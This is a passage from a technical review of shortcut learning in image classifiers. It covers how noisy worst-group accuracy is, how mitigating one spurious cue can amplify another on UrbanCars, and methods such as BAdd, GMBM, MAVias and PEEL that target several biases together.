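| 3 | 16 | 50 | 80% | 70% |
| 4 | 32 | 25 | 80% | 62% |

The classifier is the same in every row. In UrbanCars, the standard error for the doubly uncommon images is about four points. Noise of that size cannot explain the drop in accuracy of about 70 points, but it could easily produce a five-point difference between two methods.

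Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied the same problem in measures of the gap between groups, such as the highest accuracy minus the lowest. They divided 5,000 simulated people evenly into between 5 and 150 groups. All six measures overstated the true gap, and the error grew with the number of groups. As a remedy they use the variance between groups, because its error has a simple formula:

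$$\text{corrected variance} = \text{measured variance} - \text{average squared standard error}$$

For the eight groups at 80%, the measured variance averages 16 squared percentage points. The squared standard error is also 4² = 16, so the corrected variance averages zero, as it should.

The usual way to estimate the uncertainty of such a number is the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test data and recalculates the score. Lum and colleagues found that this makes the problem worse, because resampling noisy data adds a second layer of noise. In 1,000 simulations where all groups were equally accurate, the ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance. Intervals corrected for both layers of noise contained it more than 99% of the time.

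Their correction applies to the variance, not the minimum. A simple safeguard for worst-group accuracy is to use half the test images to find the worst group and the other half to measure its accuracy. The search then does not bias the measurement downwards, although the standard error is larger because the measurement uses fewer images.

Noise also comes from sources other than the test images. *SAGE* (2026) reports that ERM on Waterbirds has an average accuracy of 90.8 ± 0.5% and a worst-group accuracy of 73.2 ± 4.2%. A single worst-group figure for ERM is therefore a poor baseline, even on a dataset with one bias and four groups.

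### What a single minimum leaves out

Worst-group accuracy does not identify the cue responsible for the errors, even when it is measured exactly. Suppose two classifiers both score 30% when the background and the object are both uncommon. One scores 95% when only the background is uncommon and 60% when only the object is. The other scores 60% and 95%. They have the same worst-group accuracy but need different repairs. Li and colleagues raise this objection and therefore report three separate drops in accuracy. The drops also have a weakness, because a classifier that is right 60% of the time in every group has no drop.

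Shrestha and colleagues offer a family of averages instead, in which each group's weight depends on its share of the training data, p_g, raised to a power α:

$$\text{Acc}(\alpha) = \frac{\sum_g p_g^{\alpha}\,\text{Acc}_g}{\sum_g p_g^{\alpha}}$$

With α = 1, the formula gives average accuracy, which is 97.6% for the UrbanCars figures. With α = 0, it gives the unweighted mean of the group accuracies, 74.1%. Negative values give most weight to the rarest groups, and α = −1 gives 33.9%. Because the result depends on every group, it is less sensitive than worst-group accuracy to a chance error in one group's measured accuracy, unless α is so low that the rarest group supplies nearly all the weight.

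All of these scores depend on which groups someone has annotated. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) defines the score as the minimum over "pre-defined subgroups". If the makers of UrbanCars had recorded the background but not the object, images with an uncommon background would form one group per class. Accuracy on those images would be about 55% on the balanced test set, the mean of 82.3% and 28.4%. It would be about 80% on a test set with the same mix as the training data, because nearly all of those images would have a helpful object. Accuracy on images with both an uncommon background and an uncommon object would still be 28.4%, but the worst-group score would not show it. Shrestha and colleagues consider it unrealistic to annotate every source of bias in tasks such as answering questions about images.

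### Looking for shortcut groups without labelling them

Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, looked for groups in the parts of the image that a network uses. Their method compares three networks with the same architecture: the classifier being inspected, one trained on the same task with data in which the bias attribute is roughly balanced, and one trained to predict the attribute itself.

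For each test image, an attribution method estimates how much every region contributed to each network's answer. The researchers rank the regions and remove whatever the balanced network's ranking can explain. If the rankings of the other two networks still agree, the inspected classifier is emphasising regions associated with the attribute. A similar comparison finds regions associated with the task. They then sort the images into eight recurring patterns. Earlier work averaged attribution maps over a whole dataset, which would hide a shortcut that appears in only some images.

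The experiments used five datasets, including CelebA, Waterbirds and chest X-rays, with the bias in each deliberately strengthened. Every dataset contained several patterns, which differed in error rate and in their mix of people or backgrounds. In CelebA, where the task was to classify hair colour and the shortcut attribute was gender, the regions linked to the task were around the hair, while those linked to the shortcut were lower in the picture. Of the ten images most typical of one pattern, nine showed men and eight showed people with blond hair, and the network misclassified nine of the ten.

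That example overstates the typical difference, because Achara and colleagues illustrate the two patterns with the highest error among their ten most typical images. They also chose the number eight themselves, so it doesn't estimate how many shortcuts a network has. A fairer test used half of the test images to identify patterns with high error rates, then ranked the other half by risk. The riskiest 20% of images contained well over 20% of the errors across all the datasets and both types of network, so the patterns are useful for deciding which images to inspect first.

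The maps are weaker evidence about causes. Covering the task regions usually lowered accuracy a good deal, as expected, but covering the shortcut regions had small and inconsistent effects. In Waterbirds, it widened the gap between the best and worst groups by 0.9 to 7.4 points. A lake that fills the picture may be too spread out to cover, and the covering itself makes the image unusual. The maps can also highlight a region because two networks both ignore it more than expected, so a bright spot isn't necessarily something the classifier relies on.

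The method needs one known attribute to train the second and third networks, but it does not need a label for each pattern. An auditor who suspects several attributes has to run it once for each and compare the results.

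## Why removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Most remedies for shortcut learning were developed on datasets with a single known bias, such as Waterbirds. When Li and colleagues tested these remedies on UrbanCars, which has two biases, many reduced the errors caused by one cue but increased the errors caused by the other. They call this the Whac-A-Mole dilemma, after the arcade game in which a player hits one mole and another pops up.

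### Remedies for a single bias

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights. Each group also has its own weight. After every batch of images, the procedure multiplies each group's weight by exp(ηL_g), where η is a small constant, and rescales the group weights to sum to 1. Groups with high losses therefore count for more in the next update.

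Group DRO needs a group label for every training image. It also fails if the network fits the training set perfectly, because every group's loss is then close to zero and there is no worst group to improve. On CelebA, group DRO with ordinary settings had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%, the same as ERM. With early stopping, it reached 88.3%.

Group-balanced subsampling discards images at random until every group is the size of the smallest. In Waterbirds this leaves 4 × 56 = 224 of the 4,795 training images. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) still measured a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% with this method. Group DRO reached 87.1%, a difference well within the noise. Their ERM baseline already reached 85.5%, because they had tuned its settings for the worst group.

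Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, train a network by ERM, then replace only its last layer with one fitted on a small set of images in which all groups are the same size. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9%. The method works when the earlier layers already represent the core feature, which they often do. Even a network trained on Waterbirds without any bias-conflicting images reached 94% worst-group accuracy when the birds were shown on a plain grey background, compared with 38.4% on the usual backgrounds.

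The earlier layers do not always contain the information a retrained last layer needs. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, trained a network from scratch on cats and dogs with four planted shortcuts. Retraining only the last layer gave a worst-group accuracy of 19.0%, and retraining every layer gave 71.3%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, also found that a network can remain susceptible to spurious correlations after its last layer is retrained.

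Some methods infer the groups instead of requiring group labels. *Just Train Twice* (2021) trains a first network briefly, collects the training images that network misclassifies, and repeats them many times when training a second network. Because an early network is expected to rely on the shortcut, its errors should mostly be bias-conflicting images. Environment inference (EIIL) also starts from an early network, but uses its behaviour to split the training images into two sets, which it treats as groups.

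These methods still usually need group labels for the validation images, to choose settings and a stopping point. When Idrissi and colleagues chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. Yang and colleagues found that choosing by worst-class accuracy, which needs no group labels, works surprisingly well. However, the 20 methods in their benchmark improved results only on datasets dominated by spurious correlations or unequal class sizes.

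### Balancing one cue in UrbanCars

Li and colleagues gave three of these methods labels for the background, the object or both. The gaps below show how far accuracy fell below average on images where the background, the object or both are uncommon for the car. A negative gap means accuracy was above average.

| Labels | Method | Average accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Double gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
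| Validation only | ERM | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Background | Group DRO | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| | Subsampling | 92.6% | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| | Last layer | 97.4% | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Object | Group DRO | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| | Subsampling | 93.1% | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| | Last layer | 97.4% | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |
| Both | Group DRO | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| | Subsampling | 71.1% | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
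| | Last layer | 89.7% | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |

ERM's gaps vary slightly with the labels used to choose the stopping point, so each method is compared with the ERM baseline that used the same labels. Group DRO with background labels widened the object gap from 11.3 to 26.9 points, and subsampling with object labels widened the background gap from 15.4 to 60.2 points. Last-layer retraining widened the untargeted gap by less, but it also did less to close the targeted one.

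Labels for both cues remove the conflict but lower average accuracy, most of all with subsampling. Only 10 of the 4,000 training images in each class have both an uncommon background and an uncommon object, so subsampling cuts each of the eight groups to 10 images and keeps just 80 of the 8,000. This probably explains its average accuracy of 71.1%. Its double gap is small partly because that average is low. On images with both an uncommon background and an uncommon object, subsampling scored 64.8% and group DRO 75.2%.

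### Losing the support of a helpful cue

The double gap shrank in every row of the table, even where one of the single gaps grew. The accuracies behind the gaps explain how this can happen. These are for ERM and for subsampling with object labels, with the first column calculated from the average as before:

| | Both common | Only background uncommon | Only object uncommon | Both uncommon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
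| ERM | 99.2% | 82.2% | 86.6% | 28.8% |
| Objects balanced | 96.3% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |

Under ERM, an uncommon background usually does little harm because the object still indicates the right class, which hides part of the network's reliance on the background. After balancing, the object has little effect on the answer, so accuracy with an uncommon background is close to 30% whichever object appears.

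That reliance also seems to have grown. When the object was uncommon, changing the background from common to uncommon lowered the log-odds of a right answer by 2.8 before balancing and by 3.9 after it. This would be expected if the background was the easiest cue left. The balanced training set has only 800 images, and about 760 still have the usual background, so the network had little opportunity to learn the shape of the car.

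Alavi derived the exact condition for the loss of support in a linear model. Each cue adds log(ρ / (1 − ρ)) to the score if it agrees with the label and subtracts the same amount if it conflicts, where ρ is the share of training images in which the cue indicates the right class. Alavi assumed unlimited data and cues that are independent within each class, and removed a shortcut by giving it a random value in every training image.

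A shortcut that is right 95% of the time contributes about 3, and a core feature that is right 88% of the time contributes about 2. For images in which the core feature is right, the scores are:

| Cues that conflict | Nothing balanced | Object balanced | Both balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 |
| Background only | 2 − 3 + 3 = 2 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 |
| Both | 2 − 3 − 3 = −4 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 |

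Balancing the object turns the middle row from right to wrong, although the weight on the background is unchanged. In general, a group goes from right to wrong if its score was positive but no larger than the contribution of the cue being removed. The lowest score still rises from column to column, from −4 to −1 to 2. Alavi proved that in this model worst-group accuracy never falls when another shortcut is removed.

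Deep networks mostly followed the rule. Alavi added watermarks to a version of Waterbirds, so both the watermark and the background correlated with the type of bird. Randomising the watermark lowered accuracy on images where only the background conflicted from 91.9% to 86.2%, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 85.8%. Randomising both the watermark and the background raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

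In the cat and dog images with four shortcuts, 97.6% of the significant changes in group accuracy were in the predicted direction. The rule missed one effect in groups whose conflicting shortcuts had all been removed. Removing another shortcut should not have affected these groups, but it lowered their accuracy by 8.5 points on average. The core feature was weak in these images, and the remaining shortcuts had been correcting some of its errors.

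### Cues learned at different times

Methods that infer groups face a further problem because ERM's reliance on each cue can change during training. Li and colleagues compared ERM's predictions with the background and object labels on balanced validation images, where a network that ignored both cues would match each about half the time. After the first pass through the training data, the predictions matched the background in 82.6% of images and the object in 60.6%. After the second pass, both figures were about 71%.

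An early network's errors therefore depend on how long it was trained. After one pass through the data, most of its errors are on images with an uncommon background. If the errors were exactly the 5% of images with an uncommon background, counting each one 19 times would balance the background perfectly, but the object would still match the label in 95% of the data.

| | Background gap | Object gap | Double gap |
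|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Just Train Twice, first network stopped after one pass | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, after two passes | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| Environment inference, after one pass | 4.2 | 24.7 | 44.9 |
| Environment inference, after two passes | 21.5 | 6.8 | 49.6 |

In both methods, one extra pass reverses which gap widens. This is good evidence that the timing matters, since nothing else about either method changed. It also makes the stopping point hard to choose without labels for both cues. Someone who measured only the background gap would choose one pass and miss the larger object gap.

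### Style transfer and watermarks

The effect also appears on ImageNet, where nobody added the biases deliberately. Training on stylised images weakens texture as a cue, but the lines of a watermark stay visible in those images and can become more prominent. Adding a watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 52 points in a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images, compared with 40 points in an ordinary ResNet-50.

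Twelve points amount to only six carton images, but the average probability of "carton" on those images also rose more after stylised training, by 50 points compared with 42 after ordinary training. On images of all classes, the probability of "carton" rose less after stylised training, by 4.9 points compared with 7.6. Stylised training therefore seems to have strengthened the shortcut for real cartons but not for images in general.

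Li and colleagues also retrained only the last layer, using images altered to weaken one cue at a time. Stylised images reduced the texture gap from 69.4 to 64.0 points and increased the gain on cartons from 30 to 36. Altered backgrounds reduced the background gap slightly and increased the gain on cartons by the same amount.

Smaller changes in this experiment are hard to interpret. For example, adding watermarks in training increased the background gap from 5.19 to 5.34 points, which Li and colleagues count as amplification. But they compare five measures of reliance, and if a method had no effect and each measure moved up or down at random, at least one would look worse about 97% of the time. The large reversals in UrbanCars are much stronger evidence of amplification.

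### Methods that narrowed every gap

Some general-purpose methods avoided this trade-off in UrbanCars. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, reduced the background gap from 15.3 to 12.6 points and the object gap from 11.2 to 9.3. Spectral decoupling, which penalizes large output scores, left the background gap at 15.0 but reduced the object gap to 3.6 and the double gap to 36.1. Neither method singles out one cue, but that isn't enough to avoid the trade-off, since CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another, doesn't either and tripled the background gap.

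Alavi rebuilt UrbanCars and reran many of the methods. ERM had gaps of 8.3 points for the background, 10.1 for the object and 61.4 for both together. Just Train Twice reduced the background gap to 1.2 points but widened the object gap to 16.4, the same pattern that Li and colleagues had found after one pass. Last-layer retraining kept all three gaps below 5 points, with an average accuracy of 94.2%. It did far better than in the original study, perhaps because Alavi fitted the new layer on balanced validation images, with 125 in every group. Li and colleagues list the method as using labels for the training images.

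ShortcutProbe, by Zheng and colleagues, also kept every gap below 5 points, and it needed no group labels. It uses held-out images to estimate which directions in the network's features act as shortcuts, then retrains the last layer to rely on them less. So a method can reduce both biases without labels that identify them, at least when the network already represents the car.

*Sebra* (2025) aims to reduce several biases at once. It reports a lower average gap than earlier unsupervised methods and warns that a model with a very small gap for one attribute can still be highly biased. In Alavi's rerun, Sebra reduced the background gap to 3.8 points but had an object gap of 14.8 points. The standard deviation of the object gap over three runs was 8.0 points, so the increase in that gap could be due to chance.

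### Grouping by the wrong attribute

Balancing can also fail when there is only one spurious correlation, if the groups are wrong. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) starts from a real case in which a chest X-ray model was more accurate for one sex. Balancing the data by sex did not help. The model used chest drains and heart-monitor wires as shortcuts, and these appeared at different rates in men's and women's X-rays. The model was equally accurate for both sexes once the test data were balanced for drains and wires.

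The researchers reproduced this structure in three image datasets and one text dataset. In the X-ray dataset, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and the bias attribute was the presence of a pacemaker, which matched the label in 95% of images of one sex and 80% of the other. They applied four mitigation methods to different groupings. Grouping by the second attribute, which was sex in the X-rays, led to worse performance than ERM on unbiased test data in 10 of 16 experiments.

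Their explanation is that a grouping helps if reweighting its groups can bring the training data closer to the unbiased distribution, in which all eight combinations of label, bias attribute and second attribute are equally common. They measure the distance by KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions:

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{8} \frac18 \log \frac{1/8}{p_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of combination i after reweighting. (The paper writes the two distributions in the opposite order, but this version gives its published values.)

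| Groups balanced | Distance to the unbiased distribution |
|---|---|
| None | 0.527 |
| Second attribute | 0.527 |
| Second attribute and label | 0.527 |
| Bias attribute and label | 0.113 |
| All three | 0 |

The two sexes were already equally common, so balancing them changed nothing. Balancing the pacemaker against the label removed most of the distance. The correlation between the distance and performance ranged from 0.73 to 0.97 across groupings. Balancing on the bias attribute and the label was also better for the second attribute's own groups. Averaged over the experiments, accuracy for the worse-off of these groups was 77.9% with this method, compared with 69.9% after balancing on the second attribute and the label, and 70.5% under ERM.

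The distance explains why a grouping fails to help, but not why it does harm, since ERM has the same distance of 0.527. Alloula and colleagues suggest that the mitigation methods are less effective than ERM on the same data, so they do harm when they bring no offsetting benefit.

The distance is also a less reliable guide when there are two biases. Balancing the background in UrbanCars halves the distance, from 1.66 to 0.83. Yet with the four kinds of image weighted equally, accuracy was 74.6% under ERM and 74.5% under group DRO with background labels. Group DRO moved errors from images with an uncommon background to images with an uncommon object.

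### When to expect the effect

The effect is likely when a method acts on one cue, another cue still predicts the label, and the core feature is too weak to outweigh it. In the linear example, if the core feature contributed 4 instead of 2, it would outweigh a remaining shortcut of 3, so removing either shortcut would be enough to get every group right. This may partly explain why the watermarked birds lost only 4 to 6 points while UrbanCars lost up to 49, although subsampling also discarded 90% of the cars, whereas Alavi kept all the birds.

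Whether a second gap opens also depends on how the cues are related. If urban backgrounds always came with urban objects, balancing the background would balance the object as well, and no second gap could open. In UrbanCars the cues are independent, so balancing one does not balance the other. Real datasets probably fall somewhere in between, so it is worth checking how balancing a labelled cue changes the unlabelled ones.

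Someone with labels for only one cue can still expect accuracy on the worst group to improve a little, as it did in all of these UrbanCars experiments. Whether that improvement is worthwhile depends on how common the other groups are in use. If most cars appear with familiar objects but sometimes in unfamiliar places, subsampling by object would lower accuracy on the images with unfamiliar places from 82% to 33%, while raising it by two percentage points on the rarest images.

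## Training methods that target several biases together

Balancing one labelled shortcut tends to shift errors to another, so several research groups have designed methods that act on all the known shortcuts at once. Some of these methods need only a list of the shortcuts, while others need every training image labelled for each shortcut.

### One last layer for each alteration

The obvious way to weaken several cues is to alter the training images, for instance by swapping backgrounds and overlaying watermarks, and to train one model on the whole mixture. The alterations can interfere with each other, though, as when style transfer makes a watermark more prominent. Li and colleagues therefore keep them apart. Their Last Layer Ensemble has one shared network that computes features and several last layers on top of it. One last layer trains on unaltered images, and each of the others trains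 on images with a single type of alteration. A further classifier learns to recognise which alteration an image has undergone, and its probabilities weight the scores of the last layers:

$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_{d} P(d \mid x)\, s_d(x)$$

where d is the type of alteration and $s_d(x)$ the scores from the last layer trained on it.

The method requires knowing how many shortcuts there are and what type each one is, and having a way to alter each. It does not require shortcut labels for the training images. On UrbanCars, however, Li and colleagues used labelled validation images to choose when to stop training, based on worst-group accuracy. Swapping backgrounds also requires a way to cut the car out of its picture.

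On UrbanCars, the ensemble cut the double gap from 69.2 to 5.9 points, the background gap from 15.3 to 2.1 and the object gap from 11.2 to 2.7. Average accuracy fell by less than a point, to 96.7%. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues also tested simpler versions of the method. Lower numbers are better in every row:

| | ERM | One last layer for all alterations | Several layers, equal weights | Full method |
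|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost to the watermark | 25.4 | 6.7 | 17.8 | 6.2 |
| Gain on cartons | 30 | 18 | 36 | 10 |
| Accuracy lost on stylised images | 69.4 | 66.8 | 66.5 | 61.0 |
| Accuracy lost on drawings and other renditions | 56.2 | 52.6 | 53.6 | 54.9 |
| Accuracy lost to random backgrounds | 5.2 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The weighting matters most for watermarks. With equal weights, the gain on cartons was even larger than under ERM. The full method was best in every row except drawings, where it beat ERM by only 1.3 points. The other tests change images in much the same way as the training alterations do, so the extra classifier can recognise the change. The ensemble may therefore help less when a cue changes in a way that training did not simulate.

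### Adding the bias during training

*BAdd* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024) supplies the bias separately during training so that the main network does not need to encode it. It first trains a model to predict the bias attributes, then adds that model's features b, taken from just before the last layer, to the main network's corresponding features h. The main network's last layer classifies h + b. After training, *BAdd* discards b and retrains the last layer on h alone.

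The two-feature example from earlier shows why this can work. The shortcut there was five times as large as the core feature and matched the label in 95% of images, and the first training step pulled on the core weight with strength 0.5 and on the shortcut weight with 2.25. Suppose now that b already contributes a score of log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 towards the class that the shortcut indicates. A bias-aligned image then starts with a margin of 2.94 and pulls with a strength of only 0.05, while a conflicting one starts at −2.94 and pulls with 0.95. The average pulls become:

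$$\text{core: } 0.95\times 0.05 + 0.05\times 0.95 = 0.095 \qquad \text{shortcut: } 5\,(0.95\times 0.05 - 0.05\times 0.95) = 0$$

The few conflicting images now have as much influence as all the aligned ones together, so the first training step puts no weight on the shortcut. In BAdd itself, the last layer learns how much b contributes, so the balance is only approximate.

Sarridis and colleagues describe how the same effect unfolds during training. Under ERM, a few conflicting images push the network away from the bias, the loss on the aligned majority jumps, and the next batch pushes the network back. With b present, the loss on aligned images stays near zero and these jumps disappear. The way b is combined with h also makes a large difference. On digits whose background colour matched the label in 99.9% of training images, adding b to h gave an unbiased accuracy of 91.7%, while placing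 b beside h as extra inputs gave 36.5% and ERM gave 11.8%.

BAdd needs labels for every bias attribute, either in the training set or in another dataset from which a model can learn to predict them. The table compares BAdd on UrbanCars with the ensemble and with other methods that use the same labels. Domain-independent training is an older method that gives each value of the bias attributes its own last layer.

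| | Information about the biases used in training | Average accuracy | Double gap | Accuracy with both cues uncommon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 97.6% | 69.2 | 28.4% |
| Group DRO | Labels for both | 91.6% | 16.4 | 75.2% |
| Domain-independent | Labels for both | 89.0% | −0.4 | 89.4% |
| BAdd | Labels for both | 91.0% | 3.9 | 87.1% |
| Last Layer Ensemble | Types of shortcut | 96.7% | 5.9 | 90.8% |

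BAdd has a smaller double gap than the ensemble only because its average accuracy is lower. It is also less accurate on images where both cues are uncommon, but the test set has too few of these images to rank the last three methods reliably. The ensemble's advantage in average accuracy is clearer.

*VB-Mitigator* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve methods under one protocol and reports true worst-group accuracies. On UrbanCars, the older domain-independent training scored 86.1% in the worst group and BAdd scored 84.6%, so domain-independent training is still competitive when both biases have labels. Group DRO scored only 20.0%. Its settings are a more likely cause than the paper's explanation, which is that the method was designed for a single bias. Group DRO also did badly in the paper's tests on Waterbirds and CelebA, which have one bias each, and it reached 80.5%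 on UrbanCars when Alavi ran it.

### Several bias encoders and a penalty

Dwivedi and colleagues extend the idea behind BAdd in Generalized Multi-Bias Mitigation (GMBM), published in the same paper as their Scaled Bias Amplification score. GMBM needs a label for each of k bias attributes in every training image. In its first stage, a separate encoder for each attribute j learns to predict that attribute and produces a bias feature $b_j$. The method then adds a weighted sum of these to the image feature h:

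$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{\cos(h,\,b_j)}}{\sum_{m=1}^{k} e^{\cos(h,\,b_m)}}, \qquad h' = h + \sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha_j b_j$$

The first formula is a softmax, which turns the cosine similarities into positive weights that sum to 1. If the cosines for two biases are 0.6 and 0.2, the weights are 0.60 and 0.40. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so with two biases neither weight can fall below about 0.12. With one bias, the weight is 1 and h′ is h + b, as in BAdd. The last layer classifies h′, and training minimises the usual loss on the label plus 0.2 times the encoders' losses on their attributes.

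In the second stage, the last layer classifies h alone. The encoders are now frozen and serve only to calculate a penalty. For each bias feature, the method removes the part that points along h and keeps the rest:

$$l_j = b_j - \frac{h\cdot b_j}{\lVert h\rVert^2}\,h$$

It then minimises

$$\ell + 0.01\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(\nabla_h \ell \cdot l_j\right)^2$$

where ℓ is the usual loss on the label. The gradient $\nabla_h \ell$ describes how the loss would change if h moved slightly, so the penalty is large when a small step along $l_j$ would change the loss a lot. Take h = (2, 0) and b = (1, 1). The part of b along h is (1, 0), which leaves l = (0, 1). If the gradient is (−0.3, 0.4), the squared term is 0.16 and adds 0.0016 to the loss. At test time the encoders are gone, so the finished classifier is no larger than an ordinary one.

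Dwivedi and colleagues tested GMBM on the digits with two colour biases (FB-CMNIST) and on photographs from CelebA and COCO. In both sets of photographs, the task was to classify a person's gender. The bias attributes were lipstick and heavy makeup in CelebA, and sports or kitchen objects in COCO. They report these accuracies, in per cent:

| Dataset | Measure | ERM | BAdd | GMBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
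| FB-CMNIST, q = 0.90 | Unbiased | 82.5 | 95.6 | 96.1 |
| FB-CMNIST, q = 0.95 | Unbiased | 57.9 | 89.0 | 91.5 |
| FB-CMNIST, q = 0.99 | Unbiased | 25.5 | 69.5 | 74.6 |
| CelebA, lipstick | Unbiased | 93.2 | 95.8 | 96.7 |
| | Bias-conflicting | 89.1 | 93.0 | 94.5 |
| CelebA, makeup | Unbiased | 92.0 | 94.9 | 95.5 |
| | Bias-conflicting | 84.7 | 91.0 | 92.0 |
| COCO, sports objects | Unbiased | 70.81 | 81.28 | 83.78 |
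| | Bias-conflicting | 64.61 | 77.81 | 83.85 |
| COCO, kitchen objects | Unbiased | 73.20 | 82.91 | 83.19 |
| | Bias-conflicting | 67.36 | 83.05 | 83.35 |

### How far the results support the claims

GMBM and BAdd both perform far better than ERM on the digits and on COCO, but GMBM's lead over BAdd is less certain. Dwivedi and colleagues describe a seven-layer network, but their ERM and BAdd figures for the digits are identical to those Sarridis and colleagues had published for a network with four convolutional layers. If they reused the published figures, part of GMBM's lead could come from the different network. Their tables also do not separate GMBM's two stages, so the contribution of the penalty is unknown.

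Sarridis and colleagues had reported bias-conflicting accuracies for BAdd on CelebA of 95.1% for lipstick and 92.7% for makeup, both higher than GMBM's. The two papers probably used different test images, since ERM also scored about two points lower in the later paper. The last COCO figure in the table, 83.35, appears as 82.35 in the text of the GMBM paper, which would put GMBM slightly behind BAdd for kitchen objects.

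According to the paper's abstract, GMBM raises worst-group accuracy, but none of the paper's tables include that measure. Each bias-conflicting score for the photographs considers one attribute and averages over the other. This average can hide a much lower accuracy on images where both attributes conflict with the label, as with ERM on UrbanCars. Sarridis and colleagues also object that bias-conflicting accuracy does not extend to several interacting biases.

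Dwivedi and colleagues also write that their penalty enforces "provable invariance" to the known biases. It doesn't. A penalty with a weight of 0.01 only discourages reliance on a bias, and in some cases it hardly does that. With two classes and last-layer weights w, the penalty for one bias works out as

$$(1-p)^2\,(w\cdot l_j)^2$$

where p is the probability on the correct label. If the network classifies a bias-aligned image with p = 0.99, the first factor is 0.0001, so the penalty almost vanishes however strongly the last layer relies on the bias. The projection causes a further problem. If h points in exactly the same direction as $b_j$, then $l_j$ is zero and so is the penalty, although the classifier's decision then depends entirely on the bias.

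GMBM's results on the digits also suggest that it still relies partly on colour. Its accuracy fell from 96.1% at q = 0.90 to 74.6% at q = 0.99, even though a network that ignored colour would have the same number of shapes to learn from in both cases.

The paper's definition of a spurious attribute also has problems. It calls an attribute B spurious if H(Y | B) ≈ 0, where the conditional entropy H measures how uncertain the label Y remains once B is known. The definition would therefore include any feature that nearly determines the label, even a perfect core feature such as the bird's body in Waterbirds. It would also exclude the paper's own examples. In CelebA, 66.3% of women and 0.3% of men wear heavy makeup. If men and women were equally common, knowing whether someone wears heavy makeup would still leave 0.56 of a possible 1 bit of uncertainty about gender. The accuracy results do not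 depend on the definition, since GMBM's formulas do not use it, but someone has to choose the bias attributes by hand.

### Biases that nobody has labelled

The ensemble, BAdd and GMBM all require someone to name the biases first. Some outside knowledge is unavoidable, because two causal models can produce the same training data yet differ in which feature stays reliable, according to a proof Alavi cites. If every waterbird were on water, for example, no one could tell from the images and labels whether the task was to name the bird or the habitat. Methods that look for unlabelled biases need another source for that information.

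*MAVias* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024) uses an image-tagging model to describe each training image in words, and GPT-4o to pick out the tags that are irrelevant to the class, which for a car might be "forest", "hydrant" and "road". A vision-language model turns the irrelevant tags into a feature, and training adds the scores from this feature to those from the image. The method is similar to BAdd, but uses tags instead of attribute labels. On UrbanCars, its background, object and double gaps were 4.1, 2.4 and 6.7 points, compared with a double gap of 40.1 points for the best earlier method without bias labels.

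MAVias also works when nobody has listed the biases. On ImageNet-9 pictures with random backgrounds, it scored 89.6%, compared with 85.1% for ERM, and it lost less than a point on the original pictures. But the results depend on the tags. With only 20% of the tagging vocabulary, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 79.4%, compared with 93.7% with the full vocabulary. In a manual check on UrbanCars, GPT-4o found 71.7% of the relevant tags, so the method probably treated some properties of the cars as biases. Some biases, such as a difference between two hospitals' scanners, may have no tag.

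ShortcutProbe also kept every UrbanCars gap small. It finds shortcut directions by comparing held-out images that belong to different classes but get the same label from the network. Zheng and colleagues used it to raise worst-group accuracy from 22.0% to 75.0% on chest X-rays with six combinations of race and gender. Random directions also helped, so not all of the gain comes from finding the right ones. In Alavi's tests on the hard Spawrious dog images, ShortcutProbe was no better than ERM.

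Other methods add or edit images. *Discover and Mitigate Multiple Biased Subgroups in Image Classifiers* (2024) finds several groups on which a classifier does badly, then adds similar images from an outside collection or passes the inferred groups to an existing method. *BiasEdit* (2026) detects the bias attribute and edits images to create bias-conflicting examples. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) instead keeps the network unchanged, identifies biased concepts from gradients and corrects for them at test time. The correction raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8% on Waterbirds and from 43.4% to 53.8% on CelebA. Both results are well below those of methods that retrain with bias labels.

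Alavi's method, PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn), tests each suspected bias by editing images. In the version that starts without a list of candidates, a vision-language model captions images that the classifier gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, and others that it classifies correctly with high confidence. A language model then compares the two sets of captions and suggests contextual cues that the classifier may rely on. PEEL edits each suspected cue and checks whether this changes the classifier's scores more than a placebo edit does. If so, it retrains the classifier on edited images.

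| Worst-group accuracy | UrbanCars | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 20.0% | 44.8% |
| ShortcutProbe | 88.5% | 82.4% |
| PEEL, ready-made edits | 94.1% | – |
| PEEL, generated edits | 72.0% | 42.8% |

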